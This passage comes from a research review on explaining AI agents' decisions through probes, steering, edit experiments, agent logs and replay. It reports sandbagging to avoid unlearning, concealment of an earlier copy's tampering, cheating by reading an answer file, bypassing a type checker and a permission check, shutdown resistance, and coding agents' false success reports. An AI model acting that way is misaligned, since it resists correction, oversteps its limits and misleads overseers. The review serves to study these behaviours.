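*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) states this limit mathematically. The probe with the lowest squared error returns an average over all the cases that share the same activations. The paper also notes that something in the activations can affect behaviour even if no tested probe can decode it, so a failed probe doesn't show that the decision hasn't been made yet.

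A probe can still be useful for estimating propensity, since it needs one pass through the network instead of a hundred reruns. However, the AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks cases, so an observer who wants to treat an output of 0.6 as a probability has to check the probe's outputs against some reruns.

### What steering adds

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered each model on 100 held-out requests per direction and benchmark. The table shows how often the strongest setting reversed the decision when reasoning was on.

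| Model | Benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering along an unrelated direction, taken from a true-or-false task, never reversed a decision. The effect was therefore specific to the tool-call direction.

The models often invented reasons for the new decision. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", Qwen normally explained that it could only change the volume. When steered, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two language models judged the steered reasoning. They agreed on how to classify 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen on When2Call, and found that Qwen had made up facts, default values or the user's intentions in 53 of them.

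Steering can also change which tool a model calls. Wu and colleagues switched the call to a chosen tool in 56 to 78 percent of tool pairs across eight models, compared with 0 to 1 percent without steering. Random changes of the same size switched at most 3 of 210 pairs. In the middle layers, their steering direction also worked better than one that only raised the score of the tool's name, so it captured part of the choice itself. Steering was less reliable with real software tools and failed on near-synonyms such as "send email" and "send message".

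These experiments show that adding the direction can change a decision, but not that the model had decided before it began to reason. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding it while the model wrote its reasoning, and Cox and colleagues kept adding it up to and including the final answer, so both altered much more than the model's initial leaning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they may partly have pushed the model towards a particular answer token.

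Another test by Cox and colleagues suggests that reasoning could still change the leaning. They replaced a model's correct reasoning with subtly wrong reasoning that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, where the probe was almost perfect, the five models changed between 52 and 78 percent of their answers. When an ellipsis replaced the reasoning instead, they changed at most 14 percent. The models could answer these questions without reasoning, but they often followed reasoning that implied a different answer.

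In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, Cox and colleagues' probe was much weaker on three of the four tasks, and steering had almost no effect on any of them. On the anachronism questions, the probe's AUROC was above 0.9, yet steering along the same direction didn't change the answers. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) warns that a direction a probe can read may not be the best one for steering. For a reasoning agent, early activations are better evidence of a propensity than of a finished decision. This fits the exact replays by Jia and colleagues, in which reasoning made the outcome less determined by what the agent had read.

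### Turning activations into words

A probe tests only for the property its builder chose, whereas a natural-language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two language models. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation, but training doesn't check whether the description is true.

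Agents with the tool did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. This is a different task from explaining why an ordinary model did something on one occasion.

### CHIVE: predicting what an edit would change

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether such tools help to explain ordinary behaviour. Their system, published in August 2026, is called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It works in four stages:

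1. The model under study writes 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of the responses to a prompt.
3. An investigator agent tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. Each edit gets 30 new responses, and another model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

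In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

Karvonen and colleagues then used the experiments as a prediction test. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and a description of one edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The test included only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15, so that few labels would depend on sampling noise.

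Some predictors could also consult the model's activations up to five times, using either a natural-language autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and a sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few labelled features. None of the predictors could run the edit. The table shows their AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, including repeats with two other predictors.

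| Evidence available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also didn't help with Qwen3-8B, with or without reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues tried more tool calls and different instructions, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better ways to use each tool, but none of this helped.

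Their explanation is that the feature the edit changes and the behaviour almost always both appear in the tools' outputs, but the causal link between them hardly ever does. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the link was explicit in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only three. Vaguer clues were more common, but the transcript usually contained the same information. Adding those clues to the transcript-based predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

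The descriptions could also mislead the predictor. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set, without naming a streamer. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. It had predicted correctly from the transcript alone. Similarly, a description of the kettle agent's activations might mention both the receipt and a refund without showing that one led to the other.

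### How far the negative result reaches

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The tools had succeeded in earlier tests on models trained to hide a secret or an odd habit, where an auditor could look for a concept in the activations that appeared nowhere in the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause was usually already in the prompt, and the auditor had to work out which of many visible features mattered.

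CHIVE's behaviours were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have clearer representations in the activations. CHIVE didn't allow steering because it would have come close to running the experiment. It also left out behaviour that occurred in fewer than 30 percent of responses, so it didn't test explanations of rare decisions.

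The test is also a stand-in for the cases where people most need activation tools. Anyone who can edit the prompt and sample new responses can measure an edit's effect directly, and a full CHIVE investigation costs only one or two dollars. Activation tools would be more valuable where no clean edit exists, such as when judging whether a model suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.

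Anthropic uses these tools in its model safety reports, and it also read activations when it investigated the 2026 security incidents. In their summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues discuss one report's claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. The claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it not held that view, so it implies a counterfactual. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence and confirming them with experiments where possible.

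Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour in each of four examples from the natural-language autoencoder paper, and the models often guessed the cause. This weakens one defence of the tools, that they suggest explanations nobody would have considered. In one example, a model had ignored a calculator's wrong output and given the right answer, apparently because it had already worked out the sum itself. Both Claude models named this cause as their first guess in all ten of their attempts. For the other three examples, the cause was among their first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time.

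### Training a model to predict its own changes

CHIVE's experiments also provide training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B their own transcripts and asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. They trained each model on roughly 40,000 such questions with known answers. On new investigations, both models became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

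The training also helped on tests with hints, although it included no such tests. In these tests, the model had given the answer that a hint favoured and was asked whether removing the hint would change that answer. The table shows how often it answered yes.

| Model and type of hint | Hint had mattered: before → after training | Hint had not mattered: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
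| Qwen3-8B, cue in an exam question | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cue in an exam question | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Before training, the smaller model answered yes to almost every question, while the larger model almost always answered no. Both improved with training, but the larger model still answered no for most of the real influences.

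A model can learn to predict these changes without inside knowledge of the target, the model whose behaviour it predicts. To test for such knowledge, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about one of the two models, then did the same with data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The training may therefore have taught general facts about the target's behaviour that another model could learn equally well.

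Training models to explain themselves in their own words was less successful. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also describe a method by Hase and Potts (2026) that trains the chain of thought to acknowledge a cue only when it mattered. It improved results by 35 percentage points in hint tests, but by only 2 points on more general questions.

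*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) adds a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can answer questions about the assistant at any point in a conversation. Its training rewards answers that match the assistant's actual behaviour, and some of the questions come from the CHIVE procedure.

The researchers tested the observer on kinds of misconduct that were not in its training data, such as changing an ethical judgement to please the user or claiming to have run code that never ran. Its average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model reading the transcript, 0.796 for an activation oracle and 0.776 for asking the assistant directly. When the observer reasoned before answering, its score fell to 0.823, perhaps because it then had to state a single rounded probability.

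Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The paper takes this as evidence that sharing weights gives the observer inside access, contrary to Karvonen and colleagues' result. But the comparison is hard to interpret. Both models also did worse than the outside model without that training, so they may have been poor judges of transcripts.

The researchers tested the observer only with yes-or-no questions, on transcripts without written reasoning. A retailer might use such an observer to flag refunds that the agent granted to please a customer, but the researchers haven't tested how accurately it would explain a refund in its own words. They also advise against using its reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

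## Testing rival explanations of a troubling action

Suppose a model reads in a document that a high score on an easy arithmetic test will stop its developer from releasing it, and then gets half the questions wrong. It may have failed on purpose to get released, or it may have concluded that the developer wanted a low score. Both explanations depend on the document, so deleting it would stop the behaviour either way. The difference matters for choosing a response, because clearer instructions should fix a misunderstanding, but a model trying to secure its own release might find another way.

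Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, call the work of telling such cases apart model incrimination, although an investigation can also clear the model. They later renamed it model forensics. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Read many complete runs, including the chain of thought, and list the explanations that fit.
2. Find a change to the prompt or the files for which two explanations predict different rates of the behaviour, then run both versions many times.
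3. Read the new runs to check that the edit changed the model's view of the situation in the intended way, and changed nothing else.
4. Look for agreement from other kinds of evidence, such as resampling the reasoning or questioning the model.

The chain of thought only has to suggest explanations, so it can be useful even when it isn't faithful. Nobody knows the true motive in these cases, so the researchers rely on agreement between methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

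An edit is most informative when the explanations predict very different rates. Suppose the kettle agent approves 60 percent of late claims from customers who mention leaving a review. An investigator suspects that the cause is either sympathy over the damage or a wish for good reviews. To test this, the investigator tells the agent that the retailer has switched reviews off. If sympathy is the cause, the rate should stay at 60 percent. If the wish for reviews is the cause, it should fall to, say, 10 percent. If the agent then approves six claims out of ten, that result is about 1,800 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. The comparison covers only these two explanations, and a third might predict the same result.

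### The settings

The article investigates four simulated settings in which a model does something troubling for unclear reasons. A later conference paper, *Model Incrimination* (2026), uses six agentic environments. The table includes the article's four settings and one of the paper's cases, the type-checking task.

| Setting | Troubling action | Some rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Funding email | Reveals a company's secrets to investors | Moral concern, legal worries, protecting the investors |
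| Sabotaged evaluation | Conceals that an earlier copy of the model tampered with a test | Consistency with the copy, objection to weapons, misunderstanding the question |
| Secret number | Reads the answer from a file | Knowing it is cheating, or taking this for the intended solution |
| Type checking | Gets round a check instead of fixing the errors | Avoiding effort, or misreading the task |
| Arithmetic test | Fails on purpose | Avoiding the consequences of a high score, or thinking the user wants a low one |

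### Why a model warned investors

In the funding email setting, the model has to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files show that its main client, a security agency in Myanmar, uses its product to track an ethnic minority. Kimi K2.5, a large downloadable model, told the investors about this in 65 percent of runs. When the researchers replaced the file containing this information with harmless content, the model never raised a concern.

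| Change to the setting | Runs in which Kimi told the investors |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The client tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| The file says investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| The file says the operations are lawful | 56% |
| The prompt says disclosure would badly damage the company | 64% |
| Several of the main reasons removed together | about 3% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that moral concern about the surveillance was the largest influence, but not the only one. Some of the other influences were hard to detect because stronger ones masked them. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only from 65 to 59 percent in the original setting. Once the researchers had removed several other reasons to speak up, the same move lowered it from 19 to 3 percent.

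Random combinations of changes, like the random subsets described earlier, are better for finding such hidden influences. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used them in more than 600,000 evaluations of 23 models, switching 12 features of the environment on and off.

How often Kimi disclosed the surveillance also depended on who would receive the email. It told the company's board in 88 percent of runs, a possible buyer in 56 percent, a reporter in 29 percent, a licensing regulator in 23 percent and landlords in 11 percent. Singh and colleagues infer that it was protecting people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. The low rate for landlords is weak evidence for this, since few people would expect such news in an email to a landlord. The low rate for the regulator is stronger evidence, because a model acting mainly to stop the surveillance would have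 good reason to inform a regulator.

Kimi's explanation of its edits to the email depended on how the researchers asked. When asked to justify each change, it cited investor protection and legal compliance nearly every time, and ethics in 84 percent of cases. When asked to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which was consistent with the edits.

### Why a model hid the tampering

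In the sabotaged evaluation, the model takes a mathematics test and finds a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy has replaced the questions with easy ones so that nobody can assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. The model then reports on a form whether it noticed anything suspicious. DeepSeek-R1 answered no in 46.9 percent of runs.

R1 might have thought that the form didn't cover the note. To check, the researchers changed the note so that the copy had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood the question.

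R1's reasoning often included the argument that it was the same model as the note's author and should act consistently with it. When the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead, R1's concealment rate fell to 7.4 percent, while the same edit at most halved the rate in the other models tested. This drop is evidence against the explanation that R1 concealed the tampering mainly because it objected to weapons, since the identity of the tamperer should then hardly matter. Greater trust in its own copy doesn't seem to explain the drop either, because doubts about the note appeared in R1's reasoning at similar rates in both versions (12.2 and 16.6 percent of runs).

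Resampling partly supported the consistency explanation. When the researchers repeatedly rejected sentences about who wrote the note and had R1 write others, concealment fell from 46.9 to 33.0 percent, about a third of the drop produced by changing the tamperer. The rest of the effect may have passed through sentences the filter missed or processing R1 never wrote down. The consistency explanation is reasonable, but the written argument for it accounts for only part of the behaviour.

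### Cheating that began with a first paragraph

In the secret number task, the model has 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess, a program responds "higher" or "lower", but 30 percent of these responses are false. The program's code shows the location of a file containing the number. Kimi K2 Thinking read the file in 76.8 percent of runs.

The model cheated much less often when the task was easier. When the program always told the truth, so repeatedly halving the range was certain to work, the model cheated in 8.1 percent of runs. In the original version, an honest player would usually fail because the program's answers were right only 70 percent of the time. Each answer carried about 0.12 bits of information, so 15 answers carried fewer than 2 of the 10 bits needed to identify the number.

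In another edit, the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, to test whether high stakes encouraged cheating. The cheating rate fell 20 points to 56.5 percent. However, the model also treated the task more often as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which is another reason to look for the file, so the fall may understate the effect of the stakes.

Chance also had a large influence. Kimi K2.5, a more capable model, cheated in only 6 of 99 runs. When the researchers kept the first paragraph of one of those six runs and resampled everything after it, the model cheated in 25 of 29 continuations. That paragraph focused on the rules of the task, including a ban on writing Python code. Kimi K2 Thinking also cheated more often when its early reasoning discussed the rules and the grading rather than the search itself. The first paragraph K2.5 happened to sample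 largely explains why it cheated in that run, though a motive might explain why cheating was an option.

### Shortcuts and effort

*Model Incrimination* also investigates a programming task. Kimi K2 Thinking has to set up an automatic type checker, which looks for a common kind of coding mistake, and then save its work. The existing code contains many such errors, and the checker blocks the save until the model fixes them. In 13 percent of runs, the model bypassed the checker, against its instructions. It sometimes wrote in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

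If the model was avoiding effort, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The rate fell smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. If the model had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised against fixing the errors when asked about the case as an outsider, but it never did. The paper concludes that the model has a real disposition towards options that take less effort.

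It was harder to establish whether the model knew the user would object. The researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and expected that a model with something to hide would choose the narrower review. The model didn't choose the narrower review more often after taking a shortcut than after doing the work properly. But it may have suspected a test, failed to see how the choice could help it, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide one. The researchers therefore treat the lack of concealment as limited evidence of innocence.

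### The dispute over o3

The arithmetic test is based on one by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In the prompt, the developer wants to determine whether the model can be deployed. According to a documentation file, if the model scores above 50 percent, the developer won't deploy it and will use "unlearning" to remove its knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1 scored 50 percent or less in about 60 percent of runs. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score brought the penalty, it scored that low in only 5 of 432 runs.

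R1's reasoning often combined the two statements and concluded that its task was to fail. Singh and colleagues made two edits to clarify what the user wanted:

- One removed the sentence about deployment, made the file longer and labelled the passage on consequences as a note for developers that models should ignore.
- The other moved that passage to a log of changes to the file. The log said that the policy still applied but that models shouldn't see it during testing.

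R1's rate fell to 6.5 percent with the developer's note and 4.2 percent with the log. The consequences still applied in both versions, so a model trying to be deployed would have had a reason to fail. The same edits lowered the rate for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 31.6 percent to zero. The article concluded that unclear instructions fully explained the behaviour of both models.

A commenter who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* disagreed. That earlier study had run a similar test on o3 and concluded that the model was at least partly avoiding the consequences. The commenter pointed out that o3 didn't underperform when a high score had harmless consequences, such as an updated spreadsheet or lost points. One of the article's authors replied that a confused model would show the same pattern, because the prompt's sentence about deployment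 conflicts with the file only if the file threatens deployment. To tell the two explanations apart, the commenter would need to remove that sentence and vary the consequences again.

The commenter already had those results, with a sample size of 200. With a minimal prompt that didn't mention deployment, the original consequences still produced an accuracy gap of 10.6 percentage points (p < 0.001). When the prompt asked for maximum performance and the only consequence was unlearning, the gap was 14.4 points (p < 0.05). The harmless consequences produced no significant gap with any of seven prompts.

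The author accepted that these results answered the objection. The author also withdrew the claim that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour, adding that the group hadn't investigated o3 rigorously and couldn't read its full chain of thought.

They still disagreed about what the two edits showed. The commenter argued that some combination of edits can almost always make misbehaviour disappear, so an investigator can nearly always conclude that the model was confused. Models are also prone to motivated reasoning, in which they conclude that the user wants what they were going to do anyway. The author answered that the group hadn't searched for edits that worked. It had developed both edits on R1, applied them to o3 unchanged, and avoided telling the model to do well.

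That is a good defence against the charge of searching, but it doesn't deal with motivated reasoning. If a model fails the test only when it has something to gain and can also find an excuse in the instructions, then either clarifying the instructions or removing the gain would stop the failure.

| Explanation | User's wishes clarified | Consequence made harmless | Deployment sentence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
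| The deployment sentence confuses the model | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| The model avoids the consequences whatever the user wants | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| The model avoids the consequences when it has an excuse | Stops | Stops | Continues if another excuse remains |
| **What o3 did** | Stopped | Stopped | Continued |

Of these explanations, only avoidance with an excuse fits all of o3's results. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different versions of the test and different measures. The file might also have confused o3 in some other way, but it is hard to see why a confused model would read a threat to its deployment as an instruction to fail and not read a threat to take away points the same way.

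An edit that stops a behaviour shows that the behaviour depended on whatever the edit removed, but something else may have been necessary too. This also leaves some doubt about R1. When the researchers added a sentence saying that they wanted an accurate picture of R1's maximum mathematical ability, it still underperformed in 34.9 percent of runs. In many of these, R1 acknowledged the sentence in its reasoning and then argued around it. Singh and colleagues took this to mean that the edit had failed to clear up the confusion, but motivated reasoning would look the same. Varying the consequences for R1, as the earlier study did for o3, would help decide between these explanations, and the author agreed that this was worth doing.

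### Whether there is a stable motive to find

Another commenter, who credited the central idea to Claude Opus 4.6, argued that the search for a motive may be misguided. After cheating in the secret number task, Kimi K2 Thinking called its solution legitimate in 16 of 20 runs. It never did so when the researchers presented the same kind of run from an outsider's point of view. R1's loyalty to its earlier copy also weakened considerably when the researchers removed the sentence "I hope you understand why I did this" from the note. On this view, each setting activates one of several patterns of reasoning, so the sensitivity to context is the finding, and no stable motive explains it.

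Singh's group has since defined a motive modestly, as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. Such a factor can depend on context, just as a driver who speeds only on empty roads has a stable, predictable habit. By this standard, whether a model has a motive depends on how well the proposed factor predicts its behaviour in new settings.

The evidence is mixed. R1 also concealed the tampering more readily for its own copy than for a whistleblower when the copy had other reasons, such as preventing surveillance. The effort explanation correctly predicted how Kimi would respond to fewer errors. But with DeepSeek V3.2, the effect of the tamperer's identity depended on the reason for the tampering, and the researchers would not be confident predicting how it would respond to a new combination of identity and reason. So the objection seems right about some models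 and settings, and it is a good reason not to infer a model's general character from a single setting.

The same commenter's exchange with Claude also raised the concern that the method may be better at explaining away bad motives than at finding them, since every investigation in the article ended with an explanation less alarming than the behaviour had suggested. The o3 dispute makes this a serious concern. Researchers could test for it with a pair of models that take the same harmful action, one on purpose and one by mistake. Singh's group has tried a simple version in which one model has secret instructions to pay money to an email address one letter away from the right one, and the other makes the same payment because the researchers have changed the address in its context. A good method should find a bad motive only in the model with the secret instructions.

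### Designing settings that separate motives

The companion article, *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, draws five rules from building more than 20 settings:

- **Several explanations should be plausible.** In one rejected setting, a model acting as a tutor refused to reveal an answer, as its instructions required, so there was little to investigate.
- **The behaviour should be surprising.** The funding email does poorly here, because developers train models to be honest and ethical.
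- **The instructions should have one clear meaning.** In an experiment by Palisade Research, models resisted being shut down until the instructions said that shutdown took priority over the task. The resistance then vanished, even when the instructions said that the developer would wipe and replace the model.
- **Nothing should nudge the model towards the behaviour.** In another setting, a note told the model to leave a file out of its report and gave it a reason to do so. If the model obeyed, nobody could tell whether it had a motive of its own.
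- **The setting should be realistic.** The secret number task fails this test, since a competent tester wouldn't leave the location of the answer in the code.

The article presents the sabotaged evaluation as a good example of clear instructions, but that setting breaks the rule about nudges because the note contains an explanation of why the earlier copy answered no on the form and an appeal for understanding. R1 may therefore have appeared loyal partly because of the appeal.

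Following all five rules is difficult because, according to the article, current models rarely misbehave in the relevant ways unless the setting is somewhat contrived. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) ran into the same difficulty when they tested Google's Gemini models for sabotage in simulated programming and research work. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs, often because they were overeager to play a role or reach a goal. Making the settings more realistic and removing nudges tended to bring sabotage close to zero. The remaining cases would be the most informative about motive, but there are very few of them. Real incidents aren't contrived, but their causes can be just as hard to separate, as Anthropic found when it investigated its models' 2026 security incidents.

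## What logs and agents' own reports record

Researchers can rerun a simulated agent thousands of times, but a retailer whose agent has already issued a refund has only the records of that run. These are usually a log of the agent's tool calls and their outputs, its chain of thought, and a summary it writes at the end.

The software around the model writes the log, which for the kettle refund contains the customer's message, the receipt, the order lookup, the policy and the refund call. The log can show what the agent did and what it had read by then, which rules out any explanation based on something the agent never saw. The chain of thought, which contains the paragraph about the cracked lid, can show which reasons the agent wrote before acting, though these may not be the ones that influenced it. The agent's summary might be "Refunded the customer because the kettle arrived damaged." The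 agent wrote this after making the payment, so the summary can't have affected the decision and can only show what the agent told the retailer.

None of these records shows what the agent would have done without the receipt. An investigator can estimate that only by restarting the agent, which requires a very complete log.

### What closing summaries leave out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with their logs. The data came from SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions between developers and programming agents, with 355,942 tool calls in total. A language model split each message into claims. Fixed rules, helped by a language model, then matched each claim to at most one logged action. On average, a closing message mentioned 9.4 percent of the agent's actions.

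Much of that gap exists because the messages are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median message had four claims, so a typical message could match at most 7 percent of the actions. In another test, a model read only the closing message and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading a file or running a command. Against the logs, its lists had a mean score of 0.20 and a median of 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match. A list of four correct actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59, so the low scores may reflect brevity more than error.

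A short summary is a problem only if it omits something the reader needs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested this with 4,799 questions about 37 programming tasks, such as what had failed and which risks remained. A language model answered the same questions from different records:

| What the reader saw | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
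| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full context, including the reasoning | 92.7% |

The most common gap was that the reports included a fact but not enough detail about it to answer the question. In one task, the agent had noticed that a password change could cause a server error on the user's other devices, but its reports left out when this would happen.

Some summaries are also wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from SWE-chat by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. They also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user objected, and 69 percent of these overstated the agent's success. One agent reported that it had fixed some missing database tables, but its new code discarded every command that would have created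 them.

### Summaries that follow an abandoned plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the closing messages with plans the agents had stated earlier. They reduced the plan, the log and the message to sequences of six types of action, then calculated

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Here R is the closing message, P is the plan and L is the log. |R| is the number of actions in the message, and LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that two sequences share in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits it. In its closing message, the agent claims that it edited the file and that the tests pass. Both steps are in the plan but only the edit is in the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

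The median index was zero across 2,327 sessions, so closing messages didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose with the share of the plan that the agent hadn't carried out (rank correlation 0.55). Messages were closer to the log when agents followed their plans and closer to the plan when agents largely abandoned them. In one session, the closing message included "All tests pass", but the only commands the agent had run were text searches of the test files.

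The measures themselves may produce part of this pattern. If a log contains no test run, the agent appears to have abandoned any tests it planned, and any claim about tests in its message has no matching action. Both happen whether or not the agent used the plan to write the message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the three records and the result barely changed, but this adjustment doesn't account for which types of action were missing.

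Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's check on how well a model extracted plans from the agents' text passed, but their other validation check failed. It tested a language model's judgments of whether the logs supported claims that the fixed rules couldn't settle. A human coder judged 99 of these claims without seeing the model's verdicts, and the two agreed on only 56 percent (Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The model found support for 67 percent of the claims and the human for 36 percent. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35 percent of all claims lacked support. They argue that the figure of one action in eleven is still safe, because a lenient model would match too many actions rather than too few.

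### What a log must hold for a replay

Replay can mean two things, which *NovaFabric* (2026), a description of a system for storing evidence of agent runs, separates. One is reconstructing a run from its stored outputs, and the other is giving the recorded inputs to a live model again. Only live reruns can measure propensity. To rerun the kettle agent from the moment before the refund, an investigator needs a log with the following contents:

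| Contents of the log | What can happen without them |
|---|---|
| Exact context | The model receives different input |
| Model version and surrounding software | A different agent makes the decision |
| Sampling settings | The reruns measure the propensity at other settings |
| Seed | The reruns can measure propensity but can't repeat the original text |
| Tool outputs | The agent reads something it didn't see before |
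| State of files, databases and running programs | Later calls return different results |

Saving the conversation as text may not preserve the exact context. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes an agent model with 35 billion parameters, explains that converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens. The program around the model may also reformat earlier messages or omit some content. The system therefore saves the ID of every token the model reads or writes.

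Logs can also be wrong. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, reports that the software in one set of experiments logged a temperature of zero for Claude models but never sent that setting to the provider. When the software couldn't find a decision in an agent's answer, it logged a default decision, which nobody could later tell apart from a real one. A log also needs to include newer settings, such as the effort level described in OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, which controls how much a model reasons.

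A log can be missing actions without looking incomplete. In a test for *DFAH-Bench* (2026), Khatchadourian deleted every tool call from the logs of 48 runs. The logs of repeated runs still matched perfectly, because none contained any tool calls. Only a comparison with a separate record kept by the software that ran the tools revealed all the deletions.

### How closely replays match the original

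*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that saves the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision, which takes about 23 millionths of a second per step. Chawla and Koul replayed six recorded failures, including a refund of the wrong amount, 20 times each and got identical results. However, they used a program with fixed answers in place of the model, so the test doesn't show that a live model would produce identical results. The system can also run selected steps with new code while taking the others from the log. The retailer could use this to check whether a new spending limit would have blocked a recorded refund.

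It's harder to confirm that a restored environment matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated environment at 24 points and continued from each with a fixed script in place of a model. Some tool calls failed at random. The restored data matched the original byte for byte, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when 5 percent of calls failed, and in 20 of 24 when 20 percent did.

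The saved data lacked the current position in the random-number sequence that determined which calls failed. Comparing restored copies wouldn't have revealed this, because five restored copies always agreed with one another. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, all 24 continuations matched at both failure rates. The task's final result had been the same every time, so an investigator who checked only the outcome would have missed the differences.

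The number of matches also depends on what the investigator compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, without calling the model. With the documented settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed text, database changes and test results. When they reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the extra matches came from printed text about when a login would expire. When they ignored printed text, 66 runs matched with the documented settings and 70 with the resets.

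A replay can pass all these checks and still behave differently later. In one AppWorld run, the app had issued the same login token every time the agent logged in. The replay with documented settings received 20 different tokens, but it passed because the program printed only the first. Liu and Lu then had the replay log out of its latest session and try to create a playlist with the first token, which succeeded. The same steps failed in the replay that had received a single token, as in the original run, because logging out had cancelled that token.

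Some runs can't be replayed. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* reports that re-executing the recorded commands reproduced 70 of 94 programming runs. The other 24 printed values that change between executions. Studies that drop such runs may therefore be less informative about agents that work with changing systems.

Reproducing the model's own output is even harder on a commercial service. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent recorded requests with the same seed to a model hosted by an outside provider, and none of four comparable calls produced the same text. A server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. Four calls is a very small sample, but earlier tests also found that hosted models' outputs vary.

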